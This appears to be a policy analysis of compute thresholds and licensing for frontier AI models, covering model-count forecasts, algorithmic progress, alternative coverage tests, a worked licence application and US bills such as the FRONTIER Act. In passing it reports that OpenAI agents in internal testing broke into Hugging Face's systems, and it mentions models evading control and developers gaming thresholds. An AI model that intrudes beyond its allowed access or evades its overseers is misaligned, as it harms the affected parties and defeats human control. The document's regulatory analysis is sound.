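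A developer could close most of this gap by publishing its yearly R&D chip-hours alongside the chip-hours of each final run. Readers could then calculate each run's share of the total without guessing at prices or utilisation. Rivals would learn how much computing the developer devotes to research, so it might reasonably prefer to give the yearly total to a regulator in confidence. A law with a spending threshold, such as New York's original $100 million, would need at least that much detail, because a developer could spend less than the threshold on its final run and many times the threshold on the programme behind it.

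## How many developers and models a threshold catches

A law aimed at the largest AI developers needs a test to identify them, and most lawmakers have chosen training compute. Licensing is manageable only if that test keeps selecting a small group. It did in 2025, but forecasters expected the group to grow quickly, and better training methods keep reducing the number of operations a dangerous model might need.

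### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate its training compute before the run starts, whereas it can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test and count users only after release. Heim and Koessler point out that knowing early whether a model will cross the threshold also lets developers take precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft.

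Training compute is a single number that takes little effort to calculate, and developers cannot easily lower it just to escape a rule. A company could deliberately score slightly worse on a benchmark and still have much the same product, but if it cut training compute without improving its methods, it would get a weaker model. Because using more compute costs more, a high threshold leaves out nearly all universities and start-ups.

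### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Compute is loosely linked to danger in three steps: more compute lowers prediction error, lower error brings more abilities, and more abilities allow more serious harm. Heim and Koessler accept that every step is loose and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". A video generator and a model that finds software flaws could take the same number of operations to train but pose different risks. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures.

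Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research arm, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that training compute does not reflect what people do with a model after training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers that draws on the essay, adds that cleaner data, fine-tuning and new model designs can all improve a model without more compute. Cohere also warns that developers might game a threshold instead of reducing risk. The company sells language models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the technical points are sound.

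One of Cohere's examples is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameters rather than training compute. Cohere notes that Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Falcon's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, against about 7 × 10^23 for the Llama model. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, though it had only about a twenty-second of the parameters. It also took more than twice as much compute as GPT-3, a far larger model.

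Cohere also wrote in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. That was fair for the 10^26 FLOP threshold but not for 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the start-up Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 for its Inflection-2 model in 2023.

Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that a threshold need only serve as a first filter. They compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess the risks they pose. Having that many users is a sensible reason to check whether a platform is harmful, though it does not prove that it is.

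The reply supports a licence less strongly than a duty to notify a regulator. Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should trigger only duties that are reversible and impose little burden, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, other things being equal. A legislature that copied 10^26 from a reporting rule into a licensing rule would ignore that advice. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the harmless models, but also more of the dangerous ones.

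### Forecasts of the number of models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They start with the total compute used for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 3.4-fold annual growth in a detailed outside forecast and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's records. They give the outside forecast three-quarters of the weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective.

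They assume that 40 per cent of this computing goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

Kumar and Manning also have to assume what share of a year's training compute the largest run takes. At most two developers can train at that scale if the share is 50 per cent, and at most 20 can if it is 5 per cent. They allow for shares from 5 to 50 per cent, but treat some as more likely than others because they expect more companies to reach the frontier.

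| Models counted | April 2025 | Median forecast | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | – | 14 to 16 a year | 6 to 35 a year |

These figures are not forecasts of how many models a particular law will cover. They include models released only in China, which American and European rules might not reach, and video generators, which the EU may not treat as general-purpose. But they leave out companies that modify someone else's model, and Epoch AI's database misses many lesser-known models.

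Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from investment in the largest training run. Its median forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those dates would give about 120 at the start of 2029, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval. The two forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is only modestly reassuring.

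Epoch AI's forecast has a wide range, from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. The lowest figures assume that spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and that only about three models a year come near the frontier. Even then, an authority would have dozens of models to deal with by 2030. Epoch AI counts a base model and its further-trained versions, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one model. A law that treated every modified version as a new model would produce a much higher count.

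For licensing, the number of developers matters as much as the number of models, since one company can use the same security arrangements and staff for several license applications. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, so these three companies account for more than half. Only two listed models, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

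The 81 models forecast above 10^26 would come from about 30 companies if the ratio of models to developers stayed the same. The number could well be lower, because the leading companies keep adding models while others stop competing. A well-staffed authority could still manage 30 applicants, but that is far more than the two developers on the 2025 list.

Nobody outside the companies can say whether the forecasts are on track. The newest models on Epoch AI's list date from mid-2025, and only nine of its 33 compute estimates are high-precision. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25 but cannot rule out. When it tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 could actually fall below the threshold.

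The EU's AI Office sent its first information requests in August 2026, and the number of recipients gives a hint of the European total. More than 30 providers received them, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business news site. The Commission has not published the names. Although the first request concerned systemic risk, some recipients may have no model above 10^25. The official list of systemic-risk models, which the Commission must publish and keep up to date, would give a better count.

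### Letting the threshold move with the frontier

A law could keep the number of covered models steady by covering every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to catch about 15 models a year, whatever happens to the total number of models (last row of the forecast table). An authority could plan its staffing around that figure.

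Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run requires knowing how large that run was. If it is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If another company has secretly completed a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold should be 3 × 10^26, and several models would be regulated by mistake. A moving threshold therefore depends on disclosure even more than a fixed one does, because each company's status depends on its rivals' figures. A developer planning a run could not be sure in advance whether the run would exceed the threshold.

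A moving threshold also exempts models that have become no less capable. A model that needed a licence in 2026 might not need one by 2028 because larger models had appeared, even if it could still help someone attack a power grid. This makes sense if defences improve in the meantime, but not if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability.

### How better methods erode a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold can miss later models that reach the same dangerous capability with less compute. Suppose the capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed to reproduce it threefold each year. A developer would need about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost would fall from $140 million to about $1.7 million over the four years. The model trained in the fourth year would be well below both the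 American and European thresholds.

Threefold is close to the best-known estimate for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold fall each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year. The table applies these rates to the same capability.

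| Annual fall in compute needed | After two years | After four years | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^24 | $13 million |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $550,000 |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | $180,000 |

After four years, the highest cost is about 70 times the lowest. A start-up with a few million dollars could afford the run at most of these rates, but not at the slowest. The estimates are also based on how well models predict ordinary text. Nobody knows whether the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill falls at the same pace.

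Cheaper computing would speed this up. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $1.7 million run would cost about $460,000. Rising chip rents in 2026 show that the trend can stall, so the second saving is less certain than the first.

Lowering the threshold to keep pace would soon bring in smaller developers. If President Biden's October 2023 threshold had fallen by a factor of three each year, it would reach 1.2 × 10^24 operations in October 2027. All four open-weight models whose compute is easy to calculate (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Arcee AI's Trinity Large) would exceed it. An even lower threshold would cover an unmanageable number of models. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably above 10^23 operations.

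Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold over time. Evaluations may show that models just above it are fairly harmless, or society may learn to cope with capabilities that once seemed alarming. Whether to raise or lower a threshold therefore depends on evidence about particular capabilities, which compute figures cannot provide.

If small developers reach a capability four years after the leaders, governments have four years to prepare. Software companies could use the leading models to find and fix flaws before models with the same ability become cheap to train. Licensing the leaders would be worthwhile if it provided that time, even though it could not keep the capability scarce permanently.

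### Capability that the training total misses

Falling compute requirements are harder to handle because developers improve at different rates and in different ways. Three techniques cause these differences by letting some models gain far more ability than expected from their training compute.

Reinforcement learning probably let OpenAI's GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. A threshold set between their training compute levels would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Training compute is also harder for outsiders to estimate for reasoning models. Epoch AI does not infer it from benchmark scores for OpenAI's o1 and o3, because those models do much of their computation while answering.

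Distillation lets a developer gain some of a stronger model's ability without paying for the experiments behind it. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, senior US officials accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude and ChatGPT. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation. If distillation contributed a lot, K3's training compute would be a poor guide to what the model can do.

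Developers and users can also use more computing power when the model answers, known as inference compute, which doesn't add to the training total. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, 45 of them give a 90 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. For a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 45 take about 9 × 10^16 operations, less than a ten-millionth of a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

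This method works only where the user can recognise a correct answer. A hacker can run attack code and see whether it works. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to test each answer in a laboratory, so 45 attempts could take months. Inference compute therefore weakens thresholds more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Ansari points out that the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order place no requirements on inference compute. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it uses enough extra compute when answering. These figures are illustrative, and the amount of extra compute needed surely varies by task. He still considers compute thresholds a useful first screen. Users can also give models trained with 10^26 FLOP more inference compute, so the developers with the most training compute will often keep their lead. The threshold is therefore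 a fair guide to which developers are likely to be ahead, but it does not reliably show which models regulators can safely ignore.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, suggests three questions to ask about any threshold: when a developer will know that it is covered, how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because companies may decide that a law does not apply to them. The report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether they were covered, and many apparently concluded that they were not.

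| Test | Example | When the developer knows | What disclosure it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Before training | Total operations and the counting method, or chip-hours and utilisation |
| Training cost | California's SB 1047, $100 million | Before training, if prices hold | Compute or chip-hours, and the price used |
| Revenue | California's SB 53, $500 million | When the year's accounts are ready | Annual revenue |
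| Research spending | Anthropic's 2025 proposal, about $1 billion | When the year's accounts are ready | Accounts that separate AI research from other work |
| Capability | US executive order of June 2026 | After training | Access to the model, and the test and pass mark |
| Reach | EU's fallback criteria, 10,000 business users | After release | Number of users |

**Training cost.** SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined its $100 million test with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It priced training runs at average cloud rents rather than amortised cost, but the result still depended on market prices and the developer's methods. At October 2026 rents, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost well over $100 million with 16-bit numbers but could cost just under that with 8-bit ones. Applying a cost test therefore requires a price as well as all the information needed for a compute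 test.

**Revenue.** SB 53 identifies frontier developers with a compute test and uses revenue only to decide which of them have the heavier duties. Revenue is easy to audit, and the rule protects small firms, but income has little to do with danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale would escape the heavier duties, however capable its model. Used alone, a revenue test would also catch banks and supermarkets that are only experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general company measures for these reasons, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model.

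Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025 would cover developers with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. The spending test would include laboratories that spend that much but have no products. Anthropic would exceed both thresholds many times over, according to the figures in its prospectus. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million on research compute in the periods that Denain and Wu studied, so they would probably fall below the spending threshold unless their other research costs were very large.

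Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan developed this idea in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment. Under entity-based regulation, the law applies to a company based on the scale of its AI research and covers the company's conduct as a whole. Regulators don't have to decide whether a distilled or further-trained model counts as new, or how to treat reinforcement learning. Large research budgets are also harder to hide than a single training run, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

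This approach also suits models that a company has not released. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were in internal testing at the time. According to the commentary on 虎嗅网, the EU's AI Act may not reach such models, because its definition excludes models used for research and development before release. Ansari cites research supporting a broader reading, under which the Act covers systems that a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. A rule that applied to the company could avoid that dispute if its duties covered internal work.

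The disclosure requirements of a $1 billion spending threshold are harder to meet than they look, because few companies' accounts separate frontier AI research from other work. The threshold would also miss a cheap distilled model from a small company. But most of the companies near it would be well known, while outsiders may not know which developers are near a compute threshold.

**Capability.** The executive order of June 2026 comes closest to measuring the danger itself. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) reports that the order covers models based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is measured by a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold. The order would cover a small model with dangerous skills but not a huge, harmless one. Officials can also change the threshold quickly as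 defences improve.

Because the benchmark is secret, nobody outside the government can check the decision, and a developer may not know whether its model is covered until the government has tested it. The secrecy makes sense, because a published benchmark could help attackers, as well as developers who want to score just below the threshold. A test built around cyberattacks also doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and the government could not use the order to identify in advance which training runs need extra security. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company that disagrees with the result can decline to take part. A secret test would be much harder to defend if failing it meant losing permission to release a product.

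Congress faced the same choice late in 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three federal bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The regulator cannot use the result of an evaluation to decide which models to evaluate, so each bill's scope must depend on something the regulator can learn earlier.

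The EU keeps compute as the default criterion but lets the Commission add models on other grounds, including benchmark results, training data size and number of users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to dangerous models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. These powers cover many of the models that the threshold misses because of reinforcement learning or distillation, but only after someone has noticed them.

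A licensing law would do better to select companies first, based on their research spending. This test could identify the few organisations able to reach a new capability first, and a legal duty to report the compute used in every large training run would show the authority which of their runs to examine. The law would still need to cover smaller developers with unusually capable models separately, using capability tests after training. By then it would be too late to license the training, so the authority could control only the models' release and use.

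## How a compute licence would work

A government could require a licence at any of several steps in developing a large model. A developer first buys chips and installs them in a data centre, or rents them from a company that has done so. It then trains the model and may release it for others to use. The step at which the government requires a licence determines what it learns and what it can stop.

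### Where an authority could require permission

| Permission to | Who applies | What the authority sees | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | Buyer or seller | Number and type of chips, buyer's identity | That purchase, but not the use of chips the buyer already has |
| Operate a large cluster | Owner of the data centre | Location, capacity in FLOP/s, security | Running the cluster, whatever its purpose |
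| Rent cloud capacity | Customer or cloud provider | Customer's identity, amount of computing | That customer's access through that provider |
| Start a training run | Developer | Planned FLOP, chips, expected abilities, safety plans | The run, before the model exists |
| Release a model | Developer | Finished model and test results | Outside use, but not theft or use inside the company |

A chip licence comes earliest, sometimes years before the training run that worries the authority. It shows how many chips a company is acquiring but not how they will be used, because the same chips can train a model, run experiments or serve customers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests preventing developers that refuse oversight of their training runs from accumulating enough advanced chips to carry them out. This threat would work best on companies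 that still need to buy chips.

Some proposals would continue to restrict a chip's use after its sale. Under offline licensing, a chip's built-in software stops it working normally unless the owner periodically installs a new authorisation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include this among the tools for a worldwide pause on large training runs, though they acknowledge that not all such hardware controls are ready for use.

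A cluster licence limits computing capacity, not the number of operations in a training run. A cluster of 32,500 H100s, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, could complete four such runs in a year, one run four times as large, or none if its owner used it to serve customers. The authority would know the maximum amount of training the owner could do, but would need further reports to find out what the owner had trained.

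The best-known proposal for rented computing is less strict than a licence. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes identity checks like those that banks make. Cloud companies would verify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Ordinary customers would not have to wait for official permission. Egan and Heim argue that this is more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

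A developer could try to stay below the reporting level by dividing a training run among providers. Suppose it trains for a month with each of three providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider sees about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and only an authority that combines their records can see that the whole run used 10^26 FLOP.

A training licence is the most direct control on the size of a run, but the authority has to decide before there is a model to test. With a release licence, the authority acts later but has far better evidence. On its own, a release licence would not cover models still in internal testing, as the OpenAI agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. Release rules can, however, apply to foreign developers who have users in the country. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US bill, defined the models it covered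 partly by whether users in the United States could access them.

### Proposals for domestic licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, argues that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough for the most capable models. It asks governments to organise the setting of safety standards, enforce them, and require registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing. Governments could enforce the standards by requiring a licence to develop or deploy a model, and by giving a supervisory authority powers to investigate and penalise developers. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and reserved it for models that could threaten public safety on a large scale.

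The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023 was broader and had no compute threshold. An independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licences would be conditional on maintaining programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. These conditions concern how a company works, so the framework seems closer to licensing companies than to approving each training run. It did not specify how the body would judge an individual model.

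The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a more detailed bill in 2024. The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, based largely on training compute. Low-concern systems would face no restrictions. Developers of medium-concern systems would register their plans and report benchmark scores during training, and the government could halt a run if the scores were unexpectedly high. High-concern systems would need a permit before training began. The fourth tier, extremely high concern, covered systems with the most dangerous abilities. The medium tier sensibly addresses the problem that some models become far more capable than expected from their compute, but it depends on developers reporting scores honestly.

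Belfield describes a gradual route from the reporting rules of 2024 to a licence. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, then submit a risk assessment for each one, and eventually need approval before starting. He compares this to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. He thought the workload would be small because only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, each only once or twice a year. He also says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learnt to spread training across many sites.

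### One application, from plan to revocation

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, counting both pre-training and reinforcement learning. A developer plans a model with 600 billion active parameters and 25 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND formula, pre-training will take 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Reinforcement learning will add 1.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26, so the developer needs a licence.

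In the application, the developer states these totals and the inputs behind them, and says it will use 32,500 H100s for 108 days, or about 84 million chip-hours. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, those chips would perform 3.0 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the plan implies 35 per cent utilisation, which is plausible. If the developer had declared the same chip-hours but only 6 × 10^25 operations, the implied utilisation would be 20 per cent, and the authority should ask why it was so low.

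The authority can also check the plan against the developer's cloud contract. At $2 per chip-hour, the run should cost about $169 million. If the contract is for $240 million at that price, it covers 120 million chip-hours, 36 million more than the plan needs. The extra hours may be for experiments, but they would also be enough to add another 5 × 10^25 operations to the run. The authority can ask about them without assuming bad faith, though the contract does not help it judge whether the model will be dangerous.

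To get a licence, a developer would need what Belfield calls a structured case that the training run is acceptably safe, like the safety cases that operators of nuclear power plants prepare. The developer would describe the abilities it expects the model to have, how it will protect the model from theft, and how it will test it. Much of the evidence has to come from smaller or older models. A developer may be able to predict the new model's error quite accurately without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a power company's network.

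The authority also needs a legal test, and a licensing law could borrow wording from the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that does not itself license training. The test would be whether precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Officials could judge this more easily for a finished model. Before training, they would have little basis for a confident yes or no, so they would probably grant most licences with conditions.

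In this case, the authority permits up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations and requires regular reports, outside testing and protection against theft. The developer must also stop and notify the authority if the model passes a specified test of dangerous ability. If testers examined the model after every tenth of the planned compute, they would test it eight times during pre-training and twice during reinforcement learning, including once at the end. Reinforcement learning uses only a seventh of the compute but could produce much of the model's skill at hacking, so more of the tests should take place during that stage.

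The authority can estimate what a delay would cost the developer. Renting 32,500 chips at $2 an hour each costs $1.56 million a day. If the developer had no other work for the chips, a 30-day wait would cost $47 million, over a quarter of the planned cost of the run. The developer would avoid most of this expense by applying early, if the authority had a fixed deadline for decisions.

Near the end of training, the developer finds that reinforcement learning is still improving the model and wants to do three times as much of it. This would raise total compute to 1.35 × 10^26, above the licensed limit, so the developer must ask for an amendment. The authority can now judge the risk better than it could at the start because it can test the partly trained model. If the tests show little danger, it can allow the extra training. If they show that the model has become much better at finding software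 flaws, it can require stronger security first or refuse.

After training, the authority runs or commissions a final evaluation and decides whether to allow the model's release. Belfield suggests that if the results are unsatisfactory, regulators could require more tests, fine-tuning or safeguards. At this stage, the compute figure matters much less than the method of release, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that others have downloaded. A regulator might reasonably approve access through a website but refuse permission to publish the parameters.

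Suppose six months later users discover a way around the safeguards, and the authority revokes its permission. The developer can end public access quickly if it controls the servers. It may still want to use the model internally, and revoking the training licence would not prevent this because the training is finished. To stop internal use, the law would have to require a licence for possessing or running the model as well as for training and releasing it.

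### Why international limits range from 10^22 to 10^27

Several proposals for international agreements combine licensing with a ban on larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four give figures and the rest concentrate on verification. The table is based on that comparison, with chip equivalents calculated from an H100's 16-bit speed.

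| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Monitored: 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (less definite in the original) | – |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | Licensed: 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | Licensed: 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

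The table's entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues overstates how firm their proposal is. They propose forbidding training runs above some critical level, but their paper does not clearly set that level at 10^25. It mentions 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals which, if crossed, would "trigger higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the table may reflect what the group intended, even though the published text does not state a ban at that figure.

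The proposed thresholds vary partly because they apply to different kinds of rule. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, the lowest figure, while Miotti and Aguirre would ban all training above 10^27 FLOP, the highest. But the thresholds for bans alone still differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run would cost about $1.4 million at the lower of these thresholds and about $1.4 billion at the higher.

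The proposals would stop AI development at different points. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which used more than three times the draft's compute limit, and Llama 3.1 405B's, which used 38 times the limit. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would still allow a licensed run twice as large as Grok 4's, the largest publicly known. People who agree on how to count compute could still disagree about these limits if they disagree about how close AI is to having dangerous abilities.

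A low limit also leaves room for training methods to improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that took 10^27 FLOP would take 10^24 a little over six years later. Negotiators who expect a limit to be hard to lower after signing therefore have reason to start low. But a lower limit means controlling far more computing, and at 10^22 FLOP they would be monitoring runs about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3's.

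The limits on speed determine how quickly a developer could reach the limits on totals. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster just within Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months. Miotti's limit is a tenth as high, so the same run would take almost eight years, and most developers would reach the speed limit long before the total. The cluster of 32,500 H100s in the imagined application runs at about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Aguirre's plan would license it but Miotti's would forbid it, even though the training run is well below the 10^27 FLOP ban in both.

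The speed limit in Scher and colleagues' scheme is low enough to cover small clusters. Sixteen H100s at the same utilisation would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a group that stayed below the monitoring limit would struggle to complete a prohibited run on one cluster. The same cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, however, which would make the run subject to the separate limit on total operations.

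Miotti and colleagues also include a licence for modifying a model to make it more capable, however much compute the modification uses. This covers cases that a FLOP limit misses, but somebody has to decide in advance which modifications will make a model more capable. A fine-tuning run that its developer expects to make a model more polite could also make it more capable.

None of these figures could stay fixed for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would revise the limit whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. The panel would need reliable compute figures for the tested models, so such an agreement would have to require disclosure to the panel, if not to the public.

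Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four require an authority to approve training runs in advance, two license developers or users, and two require cloud providers to check their customers.

### Letting developers proceed and stopping them later

The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in the US House of Representatives, would instead let developers train and release models without asking permission. The bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to intervene if a model appeared dangerous. Its duties would begin at 10^26 operations and increase with revenue and development spending, so compute and cost would both determine who is covered, but not whether the government can stop a model.

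The ground for stopping one is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, certain harmful acts that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

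The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the suspension power in the bill as introduced. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

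These orders could restrict development and internal use as well as deployment, so the government could act before a model's release. But they would be hard to use against a training run that had not begun. In the imagined application, the authority could withhold a licence because the developer's plan left too many questions open. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the Secretary to find that the risk was present or impending, and open questions about a future model would rarely be enough to justify an order.

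The bill creates licences for inspectors, not developers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed inspector, called an independent verification organisation, and give it access to internal records. To get a licence, an inspector must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It can lose the licence if models it has verified are found to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to act. An inspector that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The government would therefore get warnings from inspectors instead of relying on licence applications from developers, although a smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations might have no inspector.

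Anthropic's draft bill, which became public on 16 October 2026, would make intervention harder. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in the District of Columbia before suspending a model, even after finding an imminent risk. The casualty and damage figures match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, which leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

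American judges can issue emergency orders within days or even hours, so having to go to court would not necessarily cause a long delay. The larger difference is that Commerce could act first under the FRONTIER Act and defend its decision afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay in use until a judge agreed with Commerce.

The draft would also bar every other federal agency and official from halting a model. Anthropic had a recent reason to care, because the government used export controls to halt two of its models on 12 June 2026 before the company restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure exclusive only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so it might leave agencies free to restrict a model on other grounds.

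*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the journalist Shakeel Hashim's two main criticisms of the bill: models would be harder to block than under the FRONTIER Act, and evaluators would register with Commerce without having to earn a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. He also called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic told the news agency AFP that the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

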